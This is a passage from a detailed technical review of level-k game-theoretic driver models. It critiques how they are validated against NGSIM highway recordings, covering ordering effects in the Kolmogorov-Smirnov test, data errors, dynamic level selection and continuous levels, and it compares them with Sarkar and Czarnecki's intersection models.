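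If the visits are copies of one choice, the test becomes too strict instead of too lenient. It counts three copies of "keep speed" as three independent pieces of evidence, so it may reject a policy that gave the action a reasonable probability. The test would then reject correct policies more than 5% of the time, and the upper limits of 81% and 68% would no longer hold. This would affect the uniform policy most, because it gives each action only a one-in-seven chance, which makes long runs of the same action very unlikely. Some of the level-k drivers' lead could then come just from a preference for steady driving. Repeating the test with only one observation every second or two would show how much of the lead comes from that preference.

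Even a well-founded pass would mostly show that a model matches routine driving. In rush-hour traffic, people spend nearly all their time following the car ahead, so a model could miss most of the lane changes and still pass in most states. This matters because surrounding drivers' lane changes exposed the faults of the two motorway controllers that Li and colleagues tested. Requiring a minimum number of visits to each state also favours routine driving, because it excludes the unusual situations in which a driver's behaviour is hardest to predict.

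### The order of the actions

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses running totals, so its result depends on the order in which the actions are listed. This makes sense for quantities with a natural order. *Goodness-of-fit tests for discrete data* (1977), a review, recommends the discrete version of the test for ordered categories and small samples. Accelerations can be ordered from hard braking to hard acceleration, but a lane change has no obvious place in that order.

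A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose that a driver visits a state three times and takes the same action each time, and we test whether the choices could have come from the uniform policy. If the action is first on the list, the driver's running total is 100% from the start, while the uniform policy's total is only 1/7. The gap is 6/7. The only sequences with a gap that large are three choices of the first action and three of the last, so:

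p = 2/343 ≈ 0.006

Now put the same action fourth. Just before it, the driver's total is zero and the uniform policy's is 3/7. Just after it, the driver's total is 100% and the uniform policy's is 4/7. The gap is 3/7 both times. Of the 343 sequences, 73 have a gap at least that large in one direction and 73 in the other, so:

p = 146/343 ≈ 0.43

The driver behaved in exactly the same way in both cases. Here are the results for every position, with the actions in the order in which Albaba and colleagues list them:

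| Position | Action taken three times | p-value | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Keep speed | 0.006 | Rejected |
| **2** | Accelerate | 0.047 | Rejected |
| **3** | Brake gently | 0.16 | Retained |
| **4** | Accelerate hard | 0.43 | Retained |
| **5** | Brake hard | 0.16 | Retained |
| **6** | Move left | 0.047 | Rejected |
| **7** | Move right | 0.006 | Rejected |

Raising small probabilities to 1% changes none of these results. Conover's method adds the probabilities for the two directions, so it counts a few sequences twice. *Problems with StatXact's One-Sample K-S Test for Discrete Distributions* quotes a software manual that describes the method as conservative for two-sided tests. In the example, the double counting is trivial, since the exact figure for the fourth position is 145/343.

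More visits reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Five identical choices of the fourth action give a p-value of about 0.18, and the driver would have to choose it nine times in a row before the test rejected the uniform policy. The exact multinomial test, which adds up the probabilities of all outcomes no more likely than the one observed, ignores the order of the actions. Three identical choices therefore give a p-value of 7/343, or about 0.02, whichever action the driver repeats.

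The papers do not say whether the test used the order in which they list the actions. If it did, keeping speed came first, and the test could easily reject the uniform policy for drivers who held a steady speed. If the researchers had instead ordered the accelerations from hard braking to hard acceleration, with a lane change at each end, keeping speed would have been fourth. The uniform policy would then have passed far more often, and the level-k drivers' advantage over it might have been smaller. The order also affects the level-k scores, but the direction can't be known without rerunning the test. Rerunning it with several orders would take little effort and would show whether the published ranking depends on this choice.

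### Three policies against one

The comparison with the uniform policy is also uneven because the level-k model consists of several policies, one for each level. The papers never state exactly how the results for these policies are combined into one score. In their 2019 review, Albaba and Yildiz test every state against levels 1, 2 and 3 separately, then report a "combined" result for comparison with the uniform policy. This most likely means a state counts as matched if any of the three levels passes. The 2020 paper uses the same procedure and refers to the level-k policies in the plural, so it probably counts matches the same way.

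If so, the level-k model gets three attempts at each state and the uniform policy gets one. Suppose that we had three policies that knew nothing more about driving than the uniform policy does, each with the same chance of passing, and that their successes were independent. At least one would pass in 1 − (1 − u)³ of the states, where u is the uniform policy's score:

| Road and minimum number of visits | One uninformed policy | Any of three uninformed policies | Level-k, continuous observations |
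|---|---|---|---|
| **US-101, three visits** | 34.0% | 71% | 76.7% |
| **US-101, five visits** | 20.5% | 50% | 72.7% |
| **I-80, three visits** | 14.9% | 38% | 71.5% |
| **I-80, five visits** | 6.3% | 18% | 64.5% |

Having three attempts could account for most of the level-k drivers' lead on US-101 at three visits, where they score the headline 77%, but only a small part of their lead on I-80 at five visits. The I-80 result at five visits is therefore the best evidence for the level-k drivers, even though its score is the lowest of the four. Having three attempts probably helps less than the table suggests, because the three levels resemble one another and will tend to pass and fail in the same states.

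Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, show how much the model's score can rise when it has more levels to choose from. They added fractional levels and searched, state by state, for the level between 0 and 3 with the highest p-value. With binned observations on US-101, this raised the score from 34.75% to 80.3%, higher than the continuous driver's. They call the improvement unsurprising because the extended model contains infinitely many policies. They also describe the whole-number model they compare it with as including level 0. Because they reprint that model's five-visit scores from the 2020 paper, the original comparison may have allowed four attempts instead of three.

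A driver's level is supposed to reflect a belief about other people, but choosing the level separately for each state also means the same driver can be at level 1 when the car ahead is close and at level 3 a moment later when it's further away. A stricter test would find the level that best fits half of a driver's states, then score only that level on the other half.

The papers also report how far the model's probabilities were from the driver's. They define the error in a state as the mean absolute difference over the actions:

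MAE = (1/n) · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The absolute differences between two sets of probabilities add up to at most 2, which happens when the sets have no action in common. With seven actions, the mean difference therefore can't exceed 2/7, or about 0.29. The 2020 paper reports average errors of up to 1.63, which make sense only as sums that weren't divided by seven. Albaba's thesis indirectly confirms this by repeating the comparison with errors one-seventh as large (0.71 becomes 0.10, and 1.51 becomes 0.22). The mistake doesn't affect any of the paper's conclusions.

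Read as sums, the errors are informative. Half the sum is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong actions. The next table gives this share for states with at least three visits:

| Road and observations | States that passed | States that failed |
|---|---|---|
| **US-101, continuous** | 36% | 76% |
| **US-101, binned** | 25% | 78% |
| **I-80, continuous** | 31% | 77% |
| **I-80, binned** | 14% | 82% |

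In the states that passed, the continuous driver still misplaced about a third of the probability. Some of that error is unavoidable, because three visits can only produce frequencies of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so even a perfect model would show some error. At five visits, the misplaced share falls to 31% on US-101 and 26% on I-80. The continuous driver passes much more often than the binned one, but its passing states fit less closely on average, perhaps because they include difficult states where the binned driver fails.

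In the states that failed, both drivers misplaced more than three-quarters of the probability, so they mostly predicted one action and the person took another. For a simulator, it would help to know which states these are, because the average scores don't separate minor errors from serious ones. A model that predicts gentle acceleration where people keep speed does little harm, but one that predicts a driver will hold back where people pull out could hide a dangerous fault in the ego vehicle.

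### Nothing fitted to the drivers

The best argument for the level-k drivers is that they were not trained on the recordings. Albaba and Yildiz used the US-101 data only to set the model's distance categories and accelerations, so they argue that overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its data, is not a concern. They also tested the same policies on the I-80 data, which they had not used at all.

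This is a serious reply, because a model fitted to recorded drivers (an approach covered in a later section) would be expected to match them. Here, a reward with four terms and a short level-0 rule produced policies that carried over from US-101 to I-80. The continuous score was only 5 points lower on I-80 at three visits and 8 points lower at five, and the binned score was higher. If the policies had depended closely on the US-101 settings, both scores should have dropped.

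The reply still leaves researchers some freedom to adjust the model. Picking the best level after seeing each state's data is a mild form of fitting. Researchers also choose the reward weights by hand and can revise them if the first results are disappointing. Albaba and Yildiz list this as an advantage in the part of their 2019 review on aircraft, noting that the reward terms and weights can be changed if the model and future data disagree. There is no sign that they tuned the highway drivers this way, but the I-80 data are a clean test only if the weights were final before they looked at the data.

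I-80 is also similar to US-101. Both are wide Californian highways that the same programme filmed at rush hour in the same year. The result shows that the policies transfer from one congested American highway to another, but it doesn't show how well they would do on a fast, half-empty road or in a country with other driving habits.

The uniform policy's score drops sharply on I-80, from 34.0% to 14.9%. Albaba and Yildiz suggest that a uniform policy models drivers' reactions there much less well. Another possible explanation is that drivers on I-80 visited each state more often, for instance because slower traffic kept them in view longer. That would give the test more power to reject any wrong model. The papers don't report the visit counts that would settle the matter.

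The researchers chose the uniform policy as their benchmark because few other driver models give probabilities over the same seven actions. They call it a minimum threshold, which is fair, but it is a very low one. A model that ignored traffic and chose each action as often as people on US-101 did overall would be almost as easy to build, and it would reflect the fact that people mostly keep a fairly steady speed and rarely change lanes. If the level-k drivers also beat that model on I-80, it would show that they had captured something about how people respond to other cars.

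### Errors in the recordings

A model can also fail to match recorded choices because the recording is wrong. The Federal Highway Administration's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006) described the NGSIM data as the most detailed and accurate field data of its kind, and the data became the standard source for research on individual drivers. *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* (Coifman and Li, 2017) estimates that the vast majority of advances based on measured traffic in the preceding decade relied on this data. It also reports that a growing minority of researchers had found unrealistic relationships in the data. *On the assessment of vehicle trajectory data accuracy*, a study in the European Commission's research repository, calls the quality of such data a "vastly underestimated problem".

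*Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models* (2014) lists obvious faults in the data, including negative speeds, negative gaps between cars, unreasonable accelerations, and vehicles that suddenly jump forwards, backwards or sideways. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduces a set of drone recordings from German motorways, adds false collisions to this list. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) found that more than 11% of accelerations in one sample of the raw data were stronger than 3 metres per second squared. One driver appeared to switch between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second.

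Most of this comes from small errors in position. As *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (2008) explains, speeds and accelerations are calculated from positions, and each step magnifies the noise. With ten positions a second, a simple calculation of acceleration divides the difference between successive changes in position by 0.1², or 0.01. An error of 1 centimetre in a single position changes the calculated acceleration at that moment by 2 metres per second squared.

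Albaba and Yildiz repaired the speeds before they calculated accelerations, which removes the worst of these errors. Smaller ones can survive. In their formula, with a step of a tenth of a second, an error of 0.1 metres per second in one neighbouring speed changes the acceleration by:

8 × 0.1 / (12 × 0.1) ≈ 0.67 m/s²

The "accelerate" action starts at 0.5, so an error that small can turn a driver who kept speed into one who accelerated.

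The same noise can put a driver in the wrong state, because the model's band for a stable gap is narrow and small errors will often push a gap out of it. If noise put one trend in ten into the wrong category, and the errors were independent, 61% of nine-car observations would contain at least one mistake. Correcting the speeds also does not remove false gaps and collisions, which come from the positions.

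The errors are worst where drivers interact most. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) overlaid the I-80 trajectories on images made from the original video. The trajectories drifted away from the vehicles, and there were errors at almost every shockwave, the moving front at which traffic slows down or speeds up again. Drivers brake and accelerate in response to others at these moments, so these moments matter most for a model of how drivers respond to each other.

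Random measurement errors make recorded drivers look more erratic than they are. This should lower the score of a model with definite predictions more than that of a vague one, so the level-k drivers may match real people somewhat better than their scores suggest, and the Intelligent Driver Model may too. Errors that last for several frames could have the opposite effect, by producing runs of identical actions that no driver chose. The 2022 study reconstructed the NGSIM trajectories from the video, and the German drone recordings are an independent source. Running the frozen level-k policies on both would separate the model's errors from errors in the recordings.

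## What happens when a level-k driver meets drivers it was not trained against?

A level-k policy is trained as a best response to level-(k − 1) drivers only, so a level-2 driver never meets another driver of level 2 or above in training. In a simulator that mixes levels, such encounters are common. They cause trouble, as the merging game suggested, because two drivers at the same level either both hold back or both push on. Köprülü and Yıldız counted how often these encounters end in a crash on a simulated slip road, then built a driver that can change level while driving.

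### Every level on one slip road

The scene has a single lane of main road, 305 metres long, and a slip road that joins it. Köprülü and Yıldız based it on the I-80 recordings, where vehicles in these two lanes averaged 9.8 metres per second with 12.7 metres to the car ahead. A driver sees the car ahead, the nearest cars ahead and behind in the other lane, its own speed and the distance to the end of the merging lane. Every half second it keeps its speed, changes it or merges. For each combination of ego driver and traffic that they tested, the researchers ran 1,050 simulations, 150 at each of seven traffic sizes from 4 to 28 cars. The ego vehicle crashed in these shares of runs:

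| Surrounding drivers | Level-1 ego driver | Level-2 ego driver | Level-3 ego driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One level below (as in training)** | 1.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| **Same level** | 20.7% | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| **Random mixture of levels 0 to 3** | 37.1% | 3.9% | 6.1% |

All three drivers crash more often among drivers of their own level than in the traffic they trained in. The crash rate rises fourteenfold for level 1, threefold for level 2 and by about two-thirds for level 3. The level-3 increase, from 29 crashes to 49, is only a little more than chance would explain. The same-level crash rates are, if anything, too low, because Köprülü and Yıldız kept the saved version of each driver that had the fewest accidents among copies of itself.

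In the merging game, the crashes came at level 2 because level-0 drivers pushed ahead. On the slip road, level-0 drivers brake early and merge only into comfortable gaps, so level-1 drivers can be bold, and they have the worst clashes with each other. Tian and colleagues, whose level-0 drivers push ahead at junctions, found the opposite. Over 2,000 runs per combination, a level-2 ego vehicle among level-2 cars had the lowest success rate. The same logic explains both results, which differ because the level-0 rules are opposite. But if boldness alternated from level to level, level-3 drivers on the slip road should clash with each other more than level-2 drivers do, and they don't. Drivers that train among imperfect neighbours may learn some caution at every level, which would weaken the pattern.

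The level-1 driver crashes even more often in mixed traffic than among other level-1 drivers, although the mix includes the level-0 drivers it was trained against. If its crash rate in the mix were a plain average of its rates in traffic made up of each of the four levels, it would have to crash in about 63% of runs among level-2 and level-3 cars. The true figure may be lower, because one unfamiliar car nearby can be enough to cause a crash. Köprülü and Yıldız did not test the level-1 driver separately against level-2 or level-3 traffic.

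They did break down the crashes in mixed-level traffic by type. Their breakdown gives level 1 in percentages and the other drivers in fractions, but it converts into whole numbers that match the totals:

| Ego driver | Hit the barrier at the end of the slip road | Merged into another car | Hit the car ahead | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 0 | 40 | 350 | 390 |
| **Level 2** | 2 | 21 | 18 | 41 |
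| **Level 3** | 7 | 30 | 27 | 64 |

Nine in ten of the level-1 driver's crashes are collisions with the car ahead, so its own merging is not the main problem. A likely cause is other cars cutting in. A level-0 driver on the slip road waits until the car behind it on the main road would need at least four seconds to reach it, unless that car is a long way back. The level-1 driver therefore trains on a main road where nobody cuts in sharply, but higher-level drivers don't follow that rule. The simulator adds to the problem by completing every merge in a single half-second step, which gives the driver behind no warning. A car would have to move sideways at 7.4 metres per second to cross a 3.7-metre lane in that time. Some of the 350 crashes may be due more to this shortcut than to level-1 reasoning.

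A level-k driver can do well among drivers it was not trained against, as long as it still predicts their behaviour correctly. At the junctions that Tian and colleagues simulated, the two most successful combinations were a level-2 car among level-1 cars and a level-1 car among level-2 cars. The second combination succeeded even though level-1 drivers plan for level-0 neighbours. Level-2 drivers go first, much as level-0 drivers do, so a level-1 driver that mistakes them for level-0 drivers still gives way.

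Researchers also disagree about whether clashes between drivers of the same level are a flaw. Tian and colleagues want these clashes in a test environment because a level-2 driver is aggressive for a reason, which makes it a more realistic hazard than a driver who acts at random. Köprülü and Yıldız regard them as a failure to model people, who adjust to the drivers around them.

### Choosing a level every half second

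Their alternative is dynamic level-k, in which the driver picks a reasoning level afresh at each time step. It takes a second round of training:

1. Train policies for levels 1, 2 and 3 in the usual way and freeze them.
2. Put a new ego vehicle on the road and give each surrounding car a level from 0 to 3 at random, with a new draw for every episode.
3. At each step, feed the ego vehicle's observation into a new network, the selector, which estimates the value of using level 1, level 2 or level 3 at that moment. Boltzmann sampling turns the three values into a choice.
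4. Feed the same observation into the frozen network for the chosen level, which picks the driving action.
5. Use the reward to update the selector, by the same deep Q-learning as before, and leave the three level policies alone.

The selector has the same structure as the other networks, except that it has three outputs, one for each level. It takes about as long to train as level 2 or level 3.

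Because both choices involve chance, the result is a weighted average of the three policies:

P(a | s) = D(1 | s) · π₁(a | s) + D(2 | s) · π₂(a | s) + D(3 | s) · π₃(a | s)

D(k | s) is the probability that the selector picks level k after observation s. Suppose the three levels would merge with probabilities of 90%, 30% and 60%, and the selector picks them 20%, 70% and 10% of the time. The driver then merges with probability 0.18 + 0.21 + 0.06 = 45%. In any one situation, the driver's probability of merging always lies between the lowest and highest of the three levels' probabilities. Köprülü and Yıldız value this limit because it keeps the driver within strategies they consider plausible for people.

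In mixed-level traffic, the dynamic driver crashed in 16 of 1,050 runs (1.5%), compared with 41 for level 2, the best of the fixed levels. Most of the improvement came from merging. The dynamic driver merged into another car 3 times, compared with 21 for level 2, and hit the car ahead 13 times, compared with 18. Among copies of itself, it crashed in 1.2% of runs.

The comparison favours the dynamic driver, because it trained in mixed-level traffic and the fixed levels did not. Its 1.5% crash rate there matches level 1's rate among level-0 cars, so both drivers do well in the kind of traffic they trained in. The comparison lacks a control driver that trains in the same mixture but chooses its accelerations and merges directly. If that driver crashed just as rarely, variety in training would explain the improvement, and the choice among levels would have added nothing to safety.

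The 1.2% is more impressive because the dynamic driver did not train among copies of itself, and every fixed level did worse when it met copies of itself. The difference between 1.2% and 1.5% is about three runs, too few to support the claim that the dynamic driver does best among its copies, but it clearly does not do worse.

### Safer, but more human?

Köprülü and Yıldız treat the low collision rates as evidence of realism. They argue that people adapt and so does the dynamic driver, so traffic made up of dynamic drivers should be closer to human traffic. They are partly right, because people merge without crashing nearly every time, and a driver that crashes in a fifth of its runs among its equals can't be a faithful model of them. But a low collision rate doesn't show that a model drives like a person, since a perfect automated driver would never crash and could drive quite differently.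 Even the dynamic driver has more than one crash in a hundred merges, which is far more than people have.

The collision count may also miss crashes in which another car hits the ego vehicle from behind, because all three listed types involve the ego vehicle running into something. A driver that avoided those collisions by braking abruptly could therefore look safer than it is.

The I-80 recordings supplied the road layout and the typical speeds and gaps, but Köprülü and Yıldız did not check the dynamic driver's choices against what drivers did in the recordings. Such a check could be made, because the recordings show which gaps drivers on the slip road accepted and refused, how far along the merging lane they moved over, and how often drivers on the main road slowed to let them in. A model could match all of this behavior and still crash occasionally because of the simulator's half-second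 merges. It could also crash less than level 2 without behaving like the recorded drivers in any of these ways.

The dynamic driver also can't adapt to the driving styles of individual neighbours, although Köprülü and Yıldız motivate the model by pointing out that human drivers do. If the van alongside has closed the gap twice, a person will usually stop trying to get in front of it. The dynamic driver can't learn this, because the selector's input covers only the present moment. Two vans at the same distance and speed get the same response, whatever they did five seconds ago. The selector does learn something useful, which is the level that works best in each kind of situation, averaged over all the neighbours in its training. Köprülü and Yıldız left memory out deliberately, because keeping a history of every nearby car would be impractical in dense traffic.

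### Working out the other driver's level

A driver with some memory could watch what a neighbour does and estimate its level. The textbook method is Bayes' theorem. If P(2) is the current belief that the other driver is at level 2, then after an action the new belief is:

P(2 | action) = P(action | 2) · P(2) / [P(action | 1) · P(1) + P(action | 2) · P(2)]

Suppose that a car approaches a roundabout and the ego driver gives each level a probability of 50%. A level-2 driver would accelerate in this position 80% of the time and a level-1 driver 20% of the time. The car accelerates, and the belief in level 2 becomes:

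0.8 · 0.5 / (0.2 · 0.5 + 0.8 · 0.5) = 0.8

Level-1 drivers brake 80% of the time and level-2 drivers 20%, so if the car then brakes, this cancels the earlier evidence and the belief returns to 50%.

*Game Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Interactions at Unsignalized Intersections* (Li, Kolmanovsky and colleagues, 2018) bases an autonomous vehicle's controller on such a model. *Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2018) develops the idea for two cars at a roundabout. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes these models as Bayesian, with each vehicle assigning a probability to the other's level and updating it as the other accelerates or brakes.

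The rule in the roundabout controller is simpler than Bayes' theorem. At each step, the controller works out what a level-1 and a level-2 driver would have done in the other car's place. If both would have done the same, as when the cars are far apart, the action reveals nothing. Otherwise, the controller checks which prediction came closer and updates its belief:

new P(2) = 0.4 · old P(2) + 0.6 · m

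Here m is 1 if the action looked like level 2 and 0 if it looked like level 1. From a starting belief of 50%, one level-2 action gives 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.8, the same as in the example above. But if the next action looks like level 1, the belief drops to 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.32, whereas Bayes' theorem returned it to 0.5.

A rule of this kind makes sense here because each level's model predicts a single definite action. Under Bayes' theorem, any other action would count as impossible, so a single action that fit only one level would make the belief certain, and later observations could not correct it if that action was misleading. However, the rule has a very short memory. The controller assumes that the other driver is at level 2 whenever its belief in level 2 is at least 0.5. With a weight of 0.6 on the latest action, a level-2 action always raises the belief to 0.6 or more, and a level-1 action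 always lowers it to 0.4 or less. The last action that distinguishes the levels therefore determines which level the controller assumes, regardless of earlier actions.

In one trial, the controller's short memory helped. A person steering the other car with a keyboard accelerated towards the roundabout, so the controller classed them as level 2 and slowed down. The person then realised they were getting too close and slowed down too. The controller switched its estimate to level 1, which a driver model with a fixed level could not have done, and went first.

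Tian and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of the roundabout against level-1 and level-2 drivers, and both cars got through without colliding, deadlocking or leaving their lanes in 93.4% of them. Seven people then drove the other car ten times each, and 62 of the 70 runs (88.6%) succeeded. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 95%, so it may not differ from the first. The researchers suspect that people drove more aggressively than they would on a real road because nothing was at stake. The test is still valuable because the people knew nothing about the controller and did not have to drive like either level. It shows that two crude categories can be enough to get past a human driver, which is less demanding than predicting everything the driver does.

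### From one neighbour to a crowd

Keeping a separate belief about each neighbour's level takes little computation, but choosing a move based on all those beliefs takes more, because the best move depends on every neighbour's level at once. With two possible levels and 20 neighbours, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and a driver that fully accounted for its uncertainty would have to evaluate its options against all of them.

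In the later junction simulator, Tian and colleagues avoided this by assigning each car its most likely level and planning as if that were certain. Planning still takes a lot of computation, because a level-2 prediction for one car requires level-1 decisions for all the others, which in turn require level-0 decisions. An ego vehicle with 20 neighbours, all at level 2, would need 62 searches to predict their actions and one to choose its own. Each search covers 1,296 sequences of actions, so the vehicle would have to examine about 82,000 sequences every quarter of a second. The simulator avoids these searches by using neural networks that copy the decisions.

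Köprülü and Yıldız argue that belief-based methods are hard to extend to crowded roads, because the two 2018 controllers handle only one other car at a time. The junction simulator provides some evidence against this. In it, an adaptive ego vehicle drove among more than 20 other cars, and its results varied less with the type of traffic than those of fixed-level drivers. By the researchers' rough estimate, it got through each junction about as reliably as the best pairings of fixed levels.

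However, only the ego vehicle was adaptive in those tests, and the drivers it classified had fixed levels. Making every surrounding driver adaptive creates a more basic problem than computing time. If two drivers at a roundabout are each estimating the other's level, neither has a fixed level to find. Each driver's next action then depends on its estimate of how the other has classified it, and level-k reasoning was supposed to remove this circularity.

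Heavy traffic also makes it harder to infer a driver's level. A driver who brakes on a busy road may be giving way, or may be responding to a car that the observer can't see. Many encounters also end before the observer has enough evidence. In one run, the adaptive vehicle and a cautious level-1 car both gave way at a roundabout for so long that the run counted as a deadlock. Tian and colleagues suggest giving more weight to each new observation. But under their revised rule, two consecutive actions that distinguish the levels are already enough to overturn any earlier belief. The delay may instead have come from moments when both levels would have acted the same way, and a larger weight would not help with those.

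Köprülü and Yıldız describe a model from economics, by Ho, Park and Su, that simplifies the problem by having a player assume that all the others share one level. The player then has only one quantity to estimate, but the assumption fits badly with a road where a driver can see both a timid driver and a pushy one.

In his 2021 thesis, Albaba accepts that fixed levels suit only short interactions and instead models how a player's expectations change over a longer one. A level-k player starts by expecting level k − 1 from the others. The modeller also specifies where the learning will end, for example at a Nash equilibrium. The model fills in the path between these two points and adjusts it as the player observes what the others do. Fixing both ends keeps a few odd observations from distorting the player's expectations, and the player does not have to work out how its own actions will change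 everyone else's. But the modeller has to know in advance where learning will end, which nobody knows for traffic on a slip road at rush hour.

### Levels between the whole numbers

Adding more levels also loosens the hierarchy. Yaldiz and Yildiz start with drivers who fall between the levels of the usual model. Suppose that in a certain state a level-0 driver turns right 80% of the time and a level-1 driver 15% of the time. A person who turns right 40% of the time fits neither level. If the probability fell linearly between the two levels, this person would be at about level 0.6.

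Yaldiz and Yildiz interpolate between reasoning levels with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing smooth curves through known points, rather than with a straight line. The method assumes that nearby inputs have similar outputs, and a formula called the kernel sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The input is the reasoning level, from 0 to 3, and the output is the probability of an action. The ordinary hierarchy supplies four known points for every action, one for each whole-number level. For each state, the method fits curves for all seven actions together, and the policy at level 1.3, for example, consists of the values of the seven curves at 1.3. No driver trains at level 1.3, so its policy is an estimate of what such a driver would do rather than a learned response to other drivers.

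The seven heights always add up to 1, but some can fall below zero, which makes no sense for a probability. Yaldiz and Yildiz repair this by raising all seven until the lowest is zero and then rescaling them. Take a policy with these values:

−0.05, 0, 0, 0, 0.05, 0.30, 0.70

Adding 0.05 to each gives a total of 1.35, and dividing by that total gives:

0, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.07, 0.26, 0.56

The repair has spread the policy's probability over more actions. The probability of its most likely action has fallen from 70% to 56%, and three actions that had zero probability now have 4% each. This could affect the comparison with recorded traffic, because spread-out predictions can pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test more easily.

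Yaldiz and Yildiz also prove that if an in-between driver mixes the whole-number levels, the best response is the level just above the one with the largest share. By this rule, the best response to 40% level 0 and 60% level 1 is level 2. The proof assumes that a player earns 1 point against someone exactly one level down and nothing against anyone else, but real payoffs are different. In the merging game, the penalty for a crash was so large that a 40% chance of meeting a level-0 driver was enough to make the merger wait, as a level-1 driver would. The theorem also applies only to true mixtures. An average of probabilities can never be negative, so the theorem doesn't cover the fitted curves where they dip below zero.

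The researchers assign a recorded driver a level on this scale separately for each state, choosing the level with the highest p-value they can find. They search by simulated annealing, which moves at random between nearby levels and accepts fewer moves to worse levels as it goes on. The search takes 50 steps from each of the four whole-number levels, so it can try about 200 levels in every state.

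The US-101 score rose from about 35% to 80%, so the added levels matched about seven in ten of the states that the whole-number levels had missed. The improvement was also widespread. In one cluster of about 80 drivers, the share of matched states rose from roughly 45% to 85%. The finer levels more than made up for the coarse, binned observations, but the comparison doesn't include a driver with both continuous levels and continuous observations.

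The journal version, *Driver modeling using a continuous policy space* (2023), presents the resulting models as more accurate and more realistic. But some of the gain must come from having more attempts to match each state. Researchers could measure this effect by building the same kind of space from four arbitrary policies and running the same search. If that space matched 60% of the states, most of the improvement would come from the extra attempts, whereas a 40% match would mean that most of it came from the level-k policies.

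Continuous levels also leave the original problem unsolved. A wider range of surrounding drivers is useful to a tester, but a driver at level 1.3 has no more experience with unfamiliar drivers than the whole-number drivers it comes from. In the US-101 comparison, the recordings determined which level applied in each state. Simulated drivers have no recordings, so they need another rule for choosing a level as traffic changes. Dynamic level-k has such a rule, and its selector could in principle choose any level between 0 and 3.

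## Can recorded driving reveal how deeply drivers reason?

Most studies of level-k drivers choose the reasoning levels in advance and then check how well the resulting policies match real drivers. Researchers can also start from what drivers did and look for the way of reasoning that best explains it. Sarkar and Czarnecki's *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (2020) does this for a busy intersection in Waterloo, Canada, comparing 25 models of how drivers decide when to turn.

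### Manoeuvres and trajectories

Sarkar and Czarnecki's models, which they call hierarchical games, split each decision into two layers. A driver first chooses a manoeuvre, such as waiting or turning, and then a trajectory, the exact path and speed for carrying it out. Sarkar and Czarnecki solve the trajectory layer first. For every combination of manoeuvres, they work out which trajectories the drivers would pick, then use the rewards from those trajectories to fill in the payoff table for the manoeuvres.

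In these models, drivers reason about each other only when they choose manoeuvres, because people can compare a few distinct options more easily than an endless range of trajectories. This simplification is sensible, but it means the study can't show whether drivers also reason strategically about trajectories.

The data came from drone footage of 3,649 vehicles and 264 pedestrians. For each turning vehicle, the researchers set up a new game every second, with a plan covering the next five seconds. This produced 12,526 games. They assumed that every driver put a weight of 0.5 on giving way to pedestrians and 0.25 each on keeping clear of other vehicles and making progress.

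They tried two kinds of level-0 driver. One is an optimist who picks the action with the best possible outcome (maxmax), and the other is a pessimist who picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad (maxmin). Neither considers what the other drivers want. A level-1 driver expects everyone else to be at level 0 and responds with a noisy best response:

P(a) = e^(λ·u(a, b)) / Σ e^(λ·u(a′, b))

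Here u(a, b) is the reward for action a if the others do b. This model is called quantal level-k. Its formula is the same as for Boltzmann exploration, with the precision λ in place of 1/T, so a higher λ means fewer mistakes. But the researchers estimate λ from recordings instead of setting it themselves.

To estimate λ, Sarkar and Czarnecki calculated how much reward each driver gave up by not taking the model's recommended action. If these shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, their average is 1/λ, so an average shortfall of 0.05 gives a λ of 20. They let λ vary with circumstances such as the traffic light and the vehicle's speed.

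The third type of model is a noisy Nash equilibrium. Drivers predict each other's manoeuvres correctly and usually choose the equilibrium manoeuvre, but they sometimes make mistakes, and worse mistakes are rarer.

### The winner changes

The noisy equilibrium explained manoeuvres best. Sarkar and Czarnecki measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which falls as likelihood rises and increases with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The best version had an AIC of −267.6. In that version, drivers chose trajectories pessimistically, considering one typical trajectory for each manoeuvre and the extremes of what a car could do. The equilibrium models also predicted unseen games better than the level-0 and level-1 models did, except that the noisy equilibrium predicted worse than any other model when drivers considered only one typical trajectory per manoeuvre.

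The method slightly favored the equilibrium models. A game can have several equilibria, and the researchers measured each driver's shortfall from whichever one was closest to what the driver did. The Los Angeles comparisons had a more serious version of this problem, since the level-k model probably had three chances to match each state.

Sarkar and Czarnecki also estimated how a population of level-0 and level-1 drivers would divide between the two levels. They report that about 52% were level 1, but their equation uses the same symbol for the level-0 share, so the level-1 share could be 48%. The split varied surprisingly little across the ten models behind this estimate, even though they include both optimists and pessimists at level 0. Perhaps the two levels would behave almost identically in most of these games. The recordings would then contain little information about the split, and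 the estimate could depend largely on where the search began.

Sarkar's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Empirical Game Theoretic Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five more models at the same intersection. In these models, level-0 drivers follow the traffic rules whatever the reward, and level-1 drivers best-respond to people they expect to follow the rules. This time the level-1 drivers fitted best, with an AIC of −225.4 for the best version. The version of the noisy equilibrium that had fitted best in 2020 now had the largest average shortfall of all 30 models.

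Adding new models can push an old winner into second place, but it can't explain a fall to last. Sarkar had also changed part of the reward, so that the distance that counted as safe depended on the type of collision that might occur instead of the driver's task, such as turning left. We can't tell whether this change caused the reversal, but the ranking of reasoning models evidently depends on details of the analysis unrelated to reasoning.

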